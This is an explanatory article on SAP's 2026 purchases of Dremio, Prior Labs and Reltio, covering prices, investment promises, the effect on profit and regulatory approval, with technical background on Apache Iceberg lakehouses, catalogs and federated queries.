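# SAP's acquisitions of Dremio and Prior Labs

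## What SAP bought, and when

SAP, the German business-software company, announced on 4 May 2026 that it had agreed to buy two much smaller firms. Dremio, from California, makes software for storing and querying large collections of company data. Prior Labs, from Freiburg in south-west Germany, makes AI models that predict from tables, for example using a list of past invoices to estimate when a customer will pay the next one. SAP completed the Dremio purchase on 6 July and the Prior Labs purchase on 16 July, according to its half-year report (SAP, 2026). It paid roughly €0.5 billion in cash for all of Dremio and roughly €0.4 billion in cash for all of Prior Labs, and promised to invest more than €1 billion in Prior Labs over four years.

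In March SAP had also agreed to buy Reltio, whose software finds and merges duplicate records. SAP presents all three acquisitions, Reltio, Dremio and Prior Labs, as parts of one plan for its data platform.

### SAP's software and the data in it

SAP sells enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which companies use to manage finance, purchasing, stock, staff and orders. The law firm Slaughter and May, in its *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2026), describes SAP as one of the world's largest enterprise software companies and notes that customers can run its ERP software on their own servers or in the cloud. SAP reported revenue of €19.4 billion for the first half of 2026, of which €12.2 billion came from cloud services. Its Cloud ERP Suite accounted for 88% of that cloud revenue.

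Almost everything in an ERP system is a row in a table. A small supplier's invoices might look like this (the names and figures are invented):

| Invoice | Customer | Amount (€) | Due | Paid | Days late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4101 | Nordwerk GmbH | 12,400 | 2 March | 2 March | 0 |
| 4102 | Hallam Ltd | 3,150 | 9 March | 28 March | 19 |
| 4103 | Nordwerk GmbH | 8,900 | 16 March | 18 March | 2 |
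| 4104 | Hallam Ltd | 5,600 | 13 April | – | ? |

Each row is one invoice, and each column is one of its properties, with a mix of names, sums of money and dates. The question mark stands for a value that a finance department would like to know in advance. A real system spreads the same information over many linked tables. The invoice row would contain a customer number that links to another table with Hallam's address, credit limit and payment terms.

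Some of the data relevant to the question mark may be outside the ERP system. Hallam's complaints may be in another vendor's support tool, and a haulier may hold the delivery records. In *Data access and integration*, Hackmann (2026), an analyst at the research firm PAC, writes that large companies keep a good deal of their business-critical data outside SAP, and sees the three acquisitions as SAP's response.

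SAP HANA Cloud is SAP's database service, which keeps data in memory so that it can record and look up transactions quickly. SAP Business Data Cloud is the platform on which customers collect and describe data from SAP and other systems and make it available for analysis and AI. According to Constellation Research's *SAP acquires Reltio to build out SAP Business Data Cloud* (2026), SAP launched the platform with Databricks, a data-platform company, about a year before the Reltio deal. Customers run AI models through another service, SAP AI Core.

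Joule is the part that users see. It began as an assistant that helped people navigate SAP's programs, and SAP is turning it into the layer where they state a goal in ordinary language and leave the steps to AI agents. An AI agent is a system that completes a task in several steps by calling on software and data sources. An agent that chases late payers might look up the open invoices, estimate which will be paid late, draft the reminders and wait for a person to approve them. SAP expected to have more than 400 agents in use by the end of 2026. At its Sapphire conference in May, about a week after it announced the two deals, it set out a vision in which agents run whole business processes and people keep control of the critical decisions.

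Such an agent needs access to the relevant records and a sound estimate of what will happen next. Dremio is meant to help with the records and Prior Labs with the estimate.

### Dremio

Dremio was founded in 2015 and is based in Santa Clara, California, according to TechTarget. SiliconANGLE's *SAP acquires Dremio, Prior Labs to enhance its tabular AI capabilities* (2026) reports that Dremio had raised more than $300 million from investors, while TechTarget puts the total at $410 million. The figures do not strictly contradict each other, but the gap is wide enough that the lower one is safer to rely on. Dremio claims thousands of organisations as customers, including Shell, TD Bank and Michelin.

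Dremio's product is a lakehouse, a data system that keeps files in cheap cloud storage but manages them as reliable database tables. The tables follow Apache Iceberg, an open table format, which is a public specification that lets different programs read and write the same files as one table. Dremio can also run federated queries, which read from several systems at once and combine the results, so a company doesn't have to copy everything into one place first. A built-in AI agent lets people ask questions without writing SQL, the standard language for querying databases.

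Dremio appeals to SAP largely because it can reach data that SAP does not hold. SAP's customers could already reach data in Databricks and in Snowflake, another large data platform, through links that SAP had built since the start of 2025. TechTarget reports that Dremio adds more outside sources, including databases on customers' own premises. Kevin Petrie, an analyst at the research firm BARC, told TechTarget this was critical because difficult migrations and worries about data sovereignty (which country's law governs the data, and who controls it) keep companies from moving everything into SAP. David Menninger of ISG Software Research saw the purchase as a sign that SAP had accepted how much of its customers' data is held elsewhere.

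### Prior Labs

Prior Labs is far younger and came out of a university research group. Frank Hutter, a machine-learning professor, led the team behind TabPFN, a model for prediction on tables. He founded the company with Noah Hollmann and Sauraj Gambhir shortly before the team published the method in *Nature* in 2025, according to the University of Freiburg's *From a Nature paper to a billion-dollar investment by SAP*. Hutter also leads research at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, which counts the company among its start-ups. Prior Labs had raised only about $9.3 million before SAP bought it, according to SiliconANGLE, and its investors included the venture-capital firm Balderton Capital. Some press reports place the company in Berlin, but its founders, in *The Next Chapter for Prior Labs*, give Freiburg as the headquarters, with offices in Berlin and New York.

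TabPFN is a tabular foundation model, meaning its makers train it once on very many tables and users then apply it to new ones without retraining it. In the invoice example, a user would give the model the three settled invoices and the open one, and it would estimate the missing number of days. (Three rows are too few to learn much from, but the procedure is the same with thousands.) The older approach is to train a separate model for each dataset and each question. SAP already had its own tabular model, SAP-RPT-1, before the deal.

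In May the founders reported over three million downloads of their open models, and by July Prior Labs (2026) reported four million for the TabPFN series. Downloads are a weak guide to regular use because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly. The named users are better evidence, though the company itself supplied the names. Hitachi uses the technology to prevent train failures, and TD, presumably the bank that Dremio also lists, uses it in financial forecasting. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award (computing's highest honour), and Bernhard Schölkopf, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, advise the company.

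SAP plans to build Dremio's technology into Business Data Cloud, while Prior Labs remains a separate legal entity with its own name and leadership.

### Reltio

Reltio makes master data management software, which compares records to find those that describe the same customer, supplier or product, and merges them into what SAP calls a "golden record". The customer in the invoice table, for example, may appear as "Hallam Ltd" in the ERP system, "Hallam Limited, Leeds" in the sales software and "HALLAM" in a spreadsheet. A program that treats these as three customers will be wrong about what Hallam owes and how it pays. SAP plans to make Reltio a core part of Business Data Cloud and to keep selling it separately for the foreseeable future.

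### Approval and closing

The dates of the three deals, all in 2026, are these:

| Company | What it makes | SAP announced the deal | Deal closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reltio | Software that merges duplicate records | 27 March | 7 May |
| Dremio | Lakehouse and federated queries | 4 May | 6 July |
| Prior Labs | Models that predict from tables | 4 May | 16 July |

SAP announced the Prior Labs closing a day after the fact, on 17 July, which is why both dates are in circulation.

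The two deals of 4 May needed clearance from Germany's competition authority, the Federal Cartel Office (Bundeskartellamt). The Office's notice of 8 July, *Übernahmen von Dremio und Prior Labs durch SAP genehmigt* (2026), announced that it had cleared both in the preliminary examination, the first stage of German merger control. Deals that raise serious doubts go on to a longer inquiry. According to MLex's *SAP wins German approval to take over Dremio, Prior Labs* (2026), the Office's president, Andreas Mundt, gave as the reason that SAP is adding to its position in data management and agent-based AI, where it competes with several larger providers.

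In 2023 SAP bought LeanIX, whose software helps companies map and plan their IT systems. The Office cleared that deal in the first stage too, and Mundt explained in the Bundeskartellamt's *SAP can take over LeanIX* (2023) that SAP had not sold such software before. But the Office first examined SAP's strong position in the German market and whether SAP could use the new bundle of products to impede competition. Mundt's reason in 2026 was based on the size of SAP's rivals. That reason concerns the market for data platforms and AI agents, where SAP is one of the smaller contenders, and has little bearing on how much choice a company has once it runs its business on SAP.

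SAP completed the Dremio purchase in July, two days before the notice appeared. SAP states that it closed the deal only after regulators had approved it, so the Office had presumably decided on Dremio some days before announcing its decision.

TechTarget places SAP's deals in a wave of consolidation among data-software companies. The wave began with Salesforce's purchase of Informatica, completed in November 2025, and continued with IBM's agreement in December to buy Confluent. Philipp Herzig, SAP's chief technology officer, said in May that the company was still looking for acquisitions. SAP has since agreed to buy TechWolf, a company in Ghent, Belgium, that uses AI to analyse the work that companies' employees do.

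### How SAP means to combine them

In its half-year report, SAP gives each company one job. Dremio brings together data from SAP and other systems, Reltio reconciles records of the same customer or supplier, and Prior Labs' models make predictions from the combined data. For invoice 4104, Dremio would let an agent read Hallam's payment history in the ERP system alongside the complaints in the support tool. Reltio would establish that both sets of records refer to the same Hallam. A Prior Labs model would then estimate how late the payment will be, and the agent could decide whether to send a reminder. According to the announcement in StorageNewsletter's *SAP to Acquire Prior Labs*, SAP intends to offer the models through AI Core, Business Data Cloud and Joule. The announcement lists payment delays first among the models' uses, ahead of supplier risk and customers likely to leave.

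The steps depend on one another. A good model will still misjudge Hallam if half of Hallam's invoices are under another name, and tidy records are of limited use to an agent that cannot forecast from them. In its two announcements of 4 May, however, SAP emphasised different problems. In the Dremio announcement, Herzig blamed stalled AI projects on data that are not ready for agents, and explicitly not on the quality of the models. In the Prior Labs announcement, SAP argued that companies need a different kind of model, because large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have only a rudimentary grasp of tables and numbers. A company may have both problems, but the claims are separate, and evidence that Dremio queries data well does not show that Prior Labs' models predict well.

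In July SAP was still saying that Business Data Cloud "will become" a lakehouse native to Iceberg and that Prior Labs "will enable" agents to predict from any table. When the deals closed, SAP owned the three companies but had not yet combined their products into one system.

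## What the deals cost SAP

When SAP announced the purchases of Dremio and Prior Labs in May, it named no price for either. It did publish one large figure, the more than €1 billion that it promised to invest in Prior Labs, and some reports took this for the price. On 23 July SAP disclosed how much cash it had paid for each company. The same day it lowered its profit forecast for 2026 because of the two deals. That makes three sums, and they measure different things:

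| Sum | Amount | What it is | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase price, cash part | About €0.5 billion for Dremio and €0.4 billion for Prior Labs | Money to the companies' former owners | July 2026 |
| Promised investment | More than €1 billion | Money for Prior Labs to spend on its work | Four years from July 2026 |
| Effect on SAP's operating profit | More than €100 million | What the two companies cost SAP to run, beyond what they earn | 2026 |

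### The purchase prices

Both deals closed after 30 June, so SAP's *Half-Year Report* (2026) covers them only in a short note on later events. SAP paid about $570 million in cash for Dremio and $460 million for Prior Labs, converted from euros at $1.14, SAP's rate at the time. It calls the cash the "main portion" of the price of Dremio and the "majority" of the price of Prior Labs, and in July it had not yet finalized either total.

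SAP paid between 1.4 and 1.9 times what Dremio had raised from investors, depending on which reported total is right, and nearly fifty times what Prior Labs had raised. Dremio had spent eleven years building software and finding customers, while at Prior Labs SAP was paying mostly for a research team and its models.

A higher figure for Prior Labs had circulated since May. According to Particle News' *SAP to acquire Prior Labs in 1 billion bet on tabular AI*, TechCrunch reported an almost all-cash deal with well over half a billion dollars paid up front. TechCrunch attributed this only to "sources" and acknowledged in *SAP bets $1.16B on 18-month-old German AI lab* (2026) that SAP had declined to give it a price.

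TechCrunch's figure and SAP's don't quite match. SAP's €0.4 billion is rounded, so the actual sum can be at most €0.45 billion. That is barely over half a billion dollars, whether converted at SAP's July rate ($513 million) or the rate TechCrunch used in May ($522 million). TechCrunch's sources may have counted payments that SAP records separately, such as money that founders receive only if they stay, which accounting rules treat as salary. This is a guess, and SAP's note mentions no such arrangement. SAP's figure is safer to use because it comes from the company's published accounts, although no auditor had reviewed them.

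### The €1 billion promise

Some reports mistook SAP's planned investment in Prior Labs for the purchase price. TechCrunch's headline said SAP was betting $1.16 billion (€1 billion) on the company, and the article explained that this was investment over four years. Hashe ran a piece under the same headline but stated that SAP was acquiring the company "for $1.16 billion". After the deal closed, the German article *SAP kauft Prior Labs* (Dobler, 2026), published on 20 July, still stated that SAP was paying a billion euros for the company ("SAP zahlt eine Milliarde Euro für Prior Labs"). SAP published the actual figure three days later.

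Other reports distinguished the purchase price from the later investment. In May, The Next Web's *SAP buys Prior Labs to anchor a European frontier AI lab* noted that the terms were undisclosed and that SAP would invest more than €1 billion over four years. The same outlet's July article, *SAP's EUR 1bn bet on AI is about tables, not chatbots* (Stan, 2026), has a looser headline, but "bet" is defensible because SAP is staking that much on Prior Labs.

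When it announced the closing, SAP treated the purchase as finished and the investment as still to come, "over the next four years". The purchase price went to the selling shareholders, while the investment goes into a company that SAP now owns. SAP promises to run the company as an independent unit, but it will own whatever the money builds. SAP can therefore change the promised investment more easily than it could change a debt to an outsider, unless the sale contract commits it to the spending.

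The purchase price and SAP's promised investment in Prior Labs add up to at least €1.4 billion by the middle of 2030. The mistaken headlines overstate the price by a factor of about 2.5 but understate this total.

### What Reltio's accounts show about the price

SAP has not yet broken down what it got for its money at Dremio and Prior Labs. It has done so, provisionally, for Reltio:

| Reltio, 7 May 2026 | € million |
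| --- | --- |
| Cash | 979 |
| Replacement of employees' share awards | 96 |
| Other liabilities | 1 |
| **Price** | **1,076** |
| Reltio shares that SAP already held | 56 |
| **Value of the whole company** | **1,132** |
| Identifiable assets minus liabilities | 431 |
| **Goodwill** | **701** |

An item like the second line could also account for the gap between cash and full price in the July deals. SAP exchanged Reltio employees' rights to shares in their company for cash that it will pay later. The part that employees had already earned counts towards the price. SAP will record the rest as staff costs in the years when employees earn it.

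Goodwill is the part of a company's value that the buyer cannot assign to separate assets. SAP valued Reltio's intangible assets, which for a software company are typically its technology and customer relationships, at €452 million. Adding Reltio's cash and other assets and subtracting its liabilities left €431 million. The remaining €701 million, or 62% of the total, is goodwill. SAP attributes it to the skills of Reltio's staff and to the benefits it expects from combining the companies, such as selling Reltio's software to existing SAP customers.

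The goodwill share at Prior Labs could well be higher, since accountants cannot list a research team as a separate asset and must count its value as goodwill. Dremio's share should be closer to Reltio's because Dremio has an established product and paying customers.

SAP checks each year whether the part of the business that holds the goodwill is still worth its book value, and writes the goodwill down if it isn't. It does not otherwise charge goodwill against profit. SAP placed Reltio's goodwill in its Applications, Technology & Support segment, which brings in about 90% of group revenue, and reported that the segment's value exceeds its book value by far more than the goodwill added. If SAP treats Dremio and Prior Labs the same way, which seems likely, either purchase could turn out badly without causing a write-down.

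### How SAP paid

On 28 May SAP borrowed €3.5 billion by selling bonds that it must repay in four parts, after two, three, five and seven years. SAP's *Quarterly Statement Q2 2026* gives the purpose as general corporate needs, including the "(re)financing of recently announced acquisitions". The term "(re)financing" fits because SAP had paid for Reltio three weeks before the bond sale but had not yet paid for Dremio or Prior Labs.

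SAP spent about €1.9 billion in cash on the three acquisitions, a little over half of what it raised from the bonds. It could have paid for them without borrowing. It expects free cash flow (the cash from its business minus spending on things such as buildings, equipment and leases) of about €10 billion in 2026, and it spent €2.6 billion buying back its own shares in the first half of that year.

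### The effect on profit

SAP lowered its forecast for 2026 non-IFRS operating profit from €11.9–12.3 billion to €11.8–12.2 billion. It attributed the cut to dilution of more than €100 million from Dremio and Prior Labs, meaning the fall in a buyer's profit when it takes over companies that cost more to run than they earn. The midpoint of the forecast fell by €0.1 billion from €12.1 billion, or about 0.8%. In the Reuters report *SAP trims 2026 profit goal, signalling cost of AI push*, Marchandon (2026) interpreted the cut as a sign of what adapting to AI costs business-software companies in the near term. The near-term cost to SAP is small, and the lower forecast still represents growth of 13% to 17% over 2025.

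SAP prepares its official accounts under the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). It also reports its own non-IFRS profit, which leaves out certain costs. For 2026, these include €340–420 million of acquisition-related charges, such as the gradual write-off of technology that SAP has bought. The €0.1 billion cut therefore includes neither the purchase prices nor that write-off, and the effect on IFRS profit will be larger.

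The dilution, however, overlaps with the promised €1 billion. Money that Prior Labs spends on salaries and rented computers counts towards the promised investment and also lowers SAP's profit in the year it is spent. If SAP spread the €1 billion evenly over four years, about €115 million would fall between 16 July and the end of December, which is close to the whole dilution SAP forecasts for both companies. SAP does not split its forecast between the two, and spending will probably start slowly, but a good part of the 2026 dilution may come from early spending of the €1 billion. In that case, the deals could reduce SAP's profit noticeably more in a full year of ownership than in 2026.

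In October SAP left its profit forecast unchanged. EconoTimes' *SAP Crosses €10 Billion in Quarterly Revenue* (2026) reports that acquisitions contributed €49 million of SAP's €10.27 billion third-quarter revenue. Reltio probably accounts for most of this, since SAP's half-year figures imply that it takes in about €39 million a quarter. That would leave roughly €10 million for Dremio and Prior Labs in their first months under SAP. This rough estimate is consistent with the two companies costing more than they earn. EconoTimes also notes that SAP publishes no separate figure for AI revenue, so outsiders cannot compare the cost of the AI acquisitions with the revenue they bring in.

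### Is Prior Labs a "frontier AI lab"?

SAP wants to turn Prior Labs into a "globally leading frontier AI lab" for structured data, meaning data in tables and databases. "Frontier lab" usually refers to companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which spend enormous sums training the most capable general models. The funding SAP has promised Prior Labs averages about €250 million a year.

A single year's money, €250 million, is about thirty times everything Prior Labs had raised before the sale, but it is modest for SAP. SAP spent €3,546 million on research and development in the first half of 2026, and at that rate €250 million is about 3.5% of a year's research budget. SAP employs some 38,000 people in research and development at an average cost of about €185,000 each, so €250 million would pay for around 1,350 of them. Leading AI researchers cost far more than the average SAP developer,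 but the sum is still too large to be for salaries alone.

The money SAP has promised Prior Labs over four years is roughly three-fifths of the €1.7 billion that Mistral AI, the French developer of language models, raised in a single funding round in September 2025. The comparison is loose because a funding round is not a yearly budget. Prior Labs will be well funded by European standards, but not at the level of a company that competes across general AI.

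Prior Labs may not need that level, because models for tables are far smaller than language models. The 2025 *Nature* paper on TabPFN reports that training the model took about two weeks on one machine with eight graphics cards. Even if later versions need a hundred times as much computing, training them would use only a small part of €250 million a year. A lab also trains many experimental models for each one it releases and needs computers to run the finished models for customers, but the budget still looks generous for developing better versions of the same product.

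Pulse 2.0's *SAP Completes Prior Labs Acquisition* lists computing infrastructure, hiring and long-term research as the uses of the money, but gives no amounts. SAP's half-year report gives more detail about the research, describing future systems that combine tables with language and images, draw on specialist knowledge and work out what causes what. A model that predicts late payment from a table of invoices does none of this. To estimate how late Hallam will pay, such a system might read the firm's complaint emails along with its payment record, and work out whether a reminder would speed up the payment or only annoy the customer.

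Models that handle language and images as well as tables cost much more to build, and €250 million a year is a plausible budget for attempting them. That work would also bring Prior Labs closer to competing with the general AI companies, which spend far more. The term "frontier lab" is reasonable for prediction from tables alone, because leading such a small field doesn't take billions of euros, but it is still an ambition for models that also handle language and images.

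## How a lakehouse stores tables that many programs can share

Dremio's product, the lakehouse, is named after the data lake and the data warehouse, two older ways of storing company data for analysis. The three differ most clearly in what happens when two programs write to the same table at once. Suppose a billing program is adding today's invoices while an overnight job, running late, is still correcting yesterday's.

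A data warehouse is a database for analysis. A single program, the database engine, controls the files, and all other programs send their changes to it. When two programs write to the same table at once, the engine puts the writes in order or makes one wait, so the table stays correct. The drawback is that other programs can reach the data only through the engine or through copies they export from it.

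A data lake is a large collection of files, usually in cheap cloud storage such as Amazon's S3. A table in it is a folder of files with the same columns. Any program with access can add or replace files, and nothing coordinates the programs. If a billing program and an overnight job both replace the same file, the second copy overwrites the first without warning. A report that runs while a program is replacing files may include only part of the change.

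A lakehouse uses the same cheap storage, but its programs follow a table format, which includes rules for changing a table. Each program writes its change to new files and then tries to add them to the table. If two programs do this at the same time, the first to try succeeds, and the second detects the change and redoes part of its work on the new version. This preserves both writes, and programs don't have to go through a single engine to reach the data.

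### From the catalog down to the rows

Dremio uses the Apache Iceberg table format. The *Iceberg Table Spec* arranges a table in levels, listed below from top to bottom. The last column uses the example of an invented company whose invoices fill 1,000 files of 128 MB each, or 128 GB in all.

| Level | What it contains | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catalog | A pointer to the table's current metadata file | One entry |
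| Metadata file | Column names and types, and a list of the table's versions | One current file |
| Manifest list | The manifests that make up one version, with a summary of each | One file per version |
| Manifest | One line per data file: its location, its row count and, usually, the lowest and highest value in each column | 10 files of 100 lines |
| Data file | The rows themselves | 1,000 files |

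In Iceberg, a version of the table is called a snapshot. The data files are usually in Parquet, a file format that stores values column by column. Programs may not alter a file after it is written, so they make every change to the table by writing new files.

A program that reads the table starts at the catalog and works down. It never has to search the storage for files, because the manifests list every file in the snapshot. A stray file in the same folder, such as one left by a crashed job, has no effect because no manifest lists it.

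### Reading one month out of 33

An analyst wants the total of all invoices due in March 2026. Assume that the company divides the table by month of due date, that it has 30 files for each month, and that the first file dates from January 2024. The table then covers a little over 33 months, and March 2026 occupies files 781 to 810. The manifest lines around them might look like this:

| Data file | Earliest due date | Latest due date | Could it contain March invoices? |
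| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 780 | 28 February | 28 February | No |
| 781 | 1 March | 2 March | Yes |
| 810 | 30 March | 31 March | Yes |
| 811 | 1 April | 1 April | No |

The query engine first reads the manifest list. Its summaries show that only two of the ten manifests cover March, so the engine opens those two and compares the dates in each line with the query. Thirty files of 128 MB each remain, a total of 3.84 GB, or 3% of the table. The analyst doesn't need to know how the company has divided the table, because the engine uses the dates in the query to find the relevant files.

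The 3.84 GB figure counts whole files and leaves out the small metadata files. An engine that needs only dates and amounts would read less, because Parquet stores each column separately. More importantly, the saving depends on invoices with similar dates being in the same files. If the company had written them in random order, nearly every file would contain dates from 2024 to 2026, so the statistics would rule out almost no files and the engine would read close to 128 GB. Imprecise bounds can slow a query but can't make it miss rows, because the rules require a file's lower bound to be no higher than any value in the file and its upper bound to be no lower than any value.

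### Correcting one invoice

Invoice 4102, to Hallam Ltd, is in the table at €3,150. Suppose a clerk finds that two digits are swapped and the amount should be €3,510. The row is in file 789, which no program may edit.

One solution is to write a new copy of the whole file, 128 MB for the sake of one row. Version 2 of Iceberg introduced a cheaper one, in which a program marks the old row as deleted and puts the corrected row in a small new file. In version 3, the latest that the Iceberg community has adopted, the mark is a deletion vector, a compact record of which rows in a file no longer count. The correction then goes as follows:

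1. The program writes a small data file with the corrected row and a deletion vector for file 789.
2. It writes new manifests that list these two additions.
3. It writes a new manifest list, which names the new manifests and the ten old ones.
4. It writes a new metadata file, with the new snapshot as the current one.
5. It asks the catalog to move the pointer from the old metadata file to the new one, on condition that the pointer still leads to the old one.

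Dremio describes much the same sequence on its blog and notes that a new snapshot refers to unchanged manifests without copying them. The last step, the commit, is atomic, meaning that it happens completely or not at all. Before the swap, everyone sees €3,150. Anyone who opens the table afterwards sees €3,510, and nobody can see both rows or neither.

A March query now has to read 31 data files and the deletion vector. One extra file makes no difference, but thousands would slow every query, so lakehouse software regularly merges small files into larger ones.

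Iceberg's designers intended it for a "slow-changing collection of files". The five steps write several files for each change, so an ERP system that records hundreds of payments a second could not use them for every payment. SAP plans for SAP HANA Cloud to handle live transactions in the combined product.

### When two programs commit at once

Vanlightly's *Understanding Apache Iceberg's Consistency Model Part 1* describes what happens if the billing program starts from the same snapshot as the correction. Both programs send the catalog requests to replace the same old metadata file, and the catalog rejects the second request because the pointer has already moved. According to Apache Iceberg's documentation, the losing program then writes new metadata based on the current state and tries again. It can usually reuse the data files and manifests it has already written, so the retry takes little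 work.

Some changes need a check before the retry. A program that is adding rows can always retry without one. A program that is replacing files must check that those files are still in the table, and one that is changing the columns must check that nobody else has changed them.

The specification leaves any further checks to each program. For example, a program might add up the March invoices and store the total as a new row. If the correction to invoice 4102 arrives during the calculation, the program can still add its row, and the stored total will be €360 too low. Iceberg allows a stricter check that would catch this, but the program has to run it. The format prevents lost writes, but protection against outdated calculations depends on the software a company uses.

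### Old versions and deleted rows

The swap leaves the old files in place. A report that opened the table before the correction can finish reading the old snapshot, with no need to lock the table. An auditor can query the table as it stood last week and see the original €3,150.

Old snapshots take up space, so companies set a minimum number to keep and a maximum age. Once a snapshot expires, the software can delete the files that no remaining snapshot uses.

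A row marked as deleted disappears from query results but stays in the data file, which matters for privacy. A company that must erase a customer's details from storage has to rewrite every file that contains them and then let the older snapshots expire.

### Finding tables and controlling access

All of this depends on the catalog's pointer, but the table specification does not standardise how programs update it through the catalog. Without a common method, every query engine would need separate code for each catalog.

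The Iceberg REST Catalog interface fills that gap with a fixed set of web requests for listing the available tables, finding a table's current metadata and committing a change. Any engine that can send these requests can work with any catalog that supports them.

Apache Polaris is an open-source catalog with this interface. The project's own description lists Spark, Flink, Trino, Doris, StarRocks and the open-source edition of Dremio among the engines that can use it, and Snowflake's *The Community Won* adds Snowflake. Polaris also lets a company set permissions in one place for all these engines. For example, an accounts clerk could be allowed to read the invoices but not the payroll, whichever engine the clerk uses. These permissions apply only to programs that go through the catalog. Someone with a password for the storage itself could open the Parquet files directly, so the company has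 to restrict that access too.

Polaris is young, and became a full project of the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit that hosts it, only in February 2026. The project described itself then as a "mature, community-governed standard" (Apache Polaris, 2026), and in its August report to the foundation's board as "healthy and active" (Apache Software Foundation, 2026).

While Iceberg and Polaris deal with data in storage, Apache Arrow, which Dremio co-created, deals with data that a program has loaded into memory. Programs traditionally arrange data in memory in their own ways, so passing a table from one to another means converting it twice, first into a format for sending and then into the receiving program's layout. Arrow gives programs a common layout that keeps the values of each column together. In the invoice table, the amounts 12,400, 3,150, 8,900 and 5,600 would be next to each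 other in memory, so a program could add them up in one pass. Another program that uses Arrow could then use the same data without converting it.

### What "net revenue" means

Iceberg stores five main facts about a column: an identification number, a name, a data type, whether values may be missing and an optional comment. These let any program read a column named net_revenue as decimal numbers, but they do not determine what the company counts as net revenue.

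The four invoices above add up to €30,050. Suppose Hallam has received a €1,000 credit note for damaged goods. The sales department ignores credit notes when it calculates net revenue and reports €30,050. Finance subtracts them and reports €29,050. Both departments have read the same files correctly. An AI agent that receives only the table has no basis for choosing between the two figures.

A comment on the column could explain the rule, but Iceberg treats it as plain text and does not require it to be complete or true. Version 4 of the format, still in draft, adds constraints, such as a rule that no two rows may have the same invoice number. Constraints can catch some bad data, but they can't supply a definition.

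Companies therefore put a semantic layer on top, a set of shared definitions in business terms. It would contain, for example, the formula for net revenue that every report and agent would use.

### SAP's planned catalog and the Knowledge Graph

SAP wants to combine the catalog and the semantic layer. In the Dremio announcement, it promised a "universal, open catalog" for SAP Business Data Cloud, built on Polaris and the REST Catalog interface. An engine would use this one catalog to find the invoice table, check its permissions, identify the system the data came from and get the meanings of the columns.

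SAP also plans to make the catalog the foundation of the SAP Knowledge Graph. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things. For example, it can record that invoice 4104 bills Hallam Ltd, that Hallam Ltd has payment terms of 30 days, and that a certain salesperson looks after Hallam Ltd. An agent can follow these links to find out whom to ask about the late payment, instead of guessing which columns in which tables belong together. SAP intends to add organisational hierarchies and regulatory classifications, such as a label for personal data.

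Polaris and the REST interface already handle finding tables and controlling access. SAP has to add the business meaning itself. In its announcement, SAP promises this meaning to every connected engine, including other vendors', but does not explain what form it would take. An engine built only for the standard interface might find a table but not receive its business definitions.

By late October 2026 SAP had built part of this. *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule* (Tredger, 2026) reports that Herzig, SAP's technology chief, described the Knowledge Graph and Business Data Cloud as generally available. But in its announcements from the same conference, SAP (2026) described the parts that matter most here as still to come. The Knowledge Graph "will incorporate" more data from outside SAP, and a new tool, Ontology Manager, "will provide" a way to build ontologies across SAP and other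 data. An ontology defines the kinds of things in a business, such as customers and invoices, and how they relate. SAP said it was adding support for Iceberg and Polaris.

Software can help write an ontology. Crotti (2026), in *From relational to semantic*, builds one for suppliers from the table structures in SAP HANA Cloud, using a product from the software company metaphacts. An AI assistant helps draft the ontology, and a person then refines it. Table structures can show that an invoice has a customer number, but someone has to write down what the company itself decides, such as whether a credit note reduces net revenue.

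Other vendors are working on the same problem. Stevens reports in *The semantic layer turns lakehouses into AI decision backbones* (2026) that Oracle's lakehouse has a semantic layer at its core and can query Iceberg tables where they are. In Constellation Research's *SAP acquires Dremio, Prior Labs* (2026), analyst Mike Ni expects the winner to be whoever best helps AI understand business context, which would favour SAP's knowledge of business processes. In the same article, analyst Holger Mueller argues that SAP has not yet worked out how to automate its data layer for AI, and that customers could have built all this with Databricks. SAP's advantage is probably greatest for its own tables, since it designed them and knows what the columns mean, but it starts with no such knowledge of the support tool that holds Hallam's complaints.

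### Iceberg and Delta Lake

Delta Lake, which Databricks created, is Iceberg's main rival. Like Iceberg, it stores data in Parquet files and keeps a record of which files belong to the current version. The main difference is where that record is kept. Delta Lake traditionally keeps a log of numbered files in the table's own folder, and a program commits by creating the file with the next number. If two programs try to create number 58, only one succeeds. Iceberg uses the catalog's pointer to ensure this.

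The choice between them matters less than it did, because large vendors increasingly support both. Constellation Research counts Databricks itself among the companies that now back Iceberg. SiliconANGLE's *Apache Iceberg interoperability reaches tipping point* (2026) reports growing use by large companies, but its reporting comes from a conference held by Snowflake, which promotes the format. Working products such as Oracle's lakehouse are better evidence.

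*Discover SAP Business Data Cloud in 2026*, an SAP slide deck by Sauer (2025), describes how Business Data Cloud worked before the Dremio deal. It kept data in Parquet files and shared them through Delta Sharing, a protocol that grew out of Delta Lake. SAP is now adding Iceberg and will keep its support for Delta Lake, the Slovenian magazine *Monitor* reported in November in *SAP odpira vrata dvosmerni izmenjavi podatkov in umetni inteligenci*. Customers who have built on Databricks therefore don't have to convert their tables.

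Snowflake users have a separate way to access SAP's data. Snowflake's *SAP® BDC Zerocopy Connector (General availability)* (2026) describes a connector that lets them query the data without making a second copy. The connector has been open to all customers since May.

Programs that support Iceberg can still differ in which versions and operations they support. A program that can handle only version 2 must reject a version 3 table, and some programs can read Iceberg tables but not write them. A company that wants to share its invoices between SAP, Snowflake and an older reporting tool has to keep the invoice table at the newest version all three can handle, even if that means doing without deletion vectors.

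## How Dremio queries data where it lies

Iceberg helps with data that a company has put into Iceberg tables, but much of the data an agent needs is stored elsewhere. For example, delivery records may be in a haulier's database, whose format the supplier doesn't control. Dremio reads such data with federated queries, which fetch only what is needed to answer a particular question.

### One query across two systems

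Suppose a credit controller asks which customers with unpaid invoices also had late deliveries in the first quarter of 2026. The invoices are in an Iceberg table. The deliveries are in the haulier's Oracle database, in a table of 200 million rows of 100 bytes each, or 20 GB. Late deliveries in that quarter make up 1% of the rows. Going by Dremio's *Architecture* and the company's Dremio blog, the query runs like this:

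1. Dremio parses the SQL text and identifies the systems that hold the tables.
2. The planner drafts a plan from the metadata of those tables and improves it in several passes. It can, for example, move the date filter ahead of the join, so that Dremio matches 2 million deliveries with invoices instead of 200 million.
3. Dremio writes a separate query for the Oracle database and puts the filter into it. Engineers call this pushdown.
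4. The Oracle database finds the 2 million late deliveries and sends them. Dremio's executors, the machines that do the reading and calculating, read the invoice files.
5. The executors join the two sets of rows in memory by customer number.
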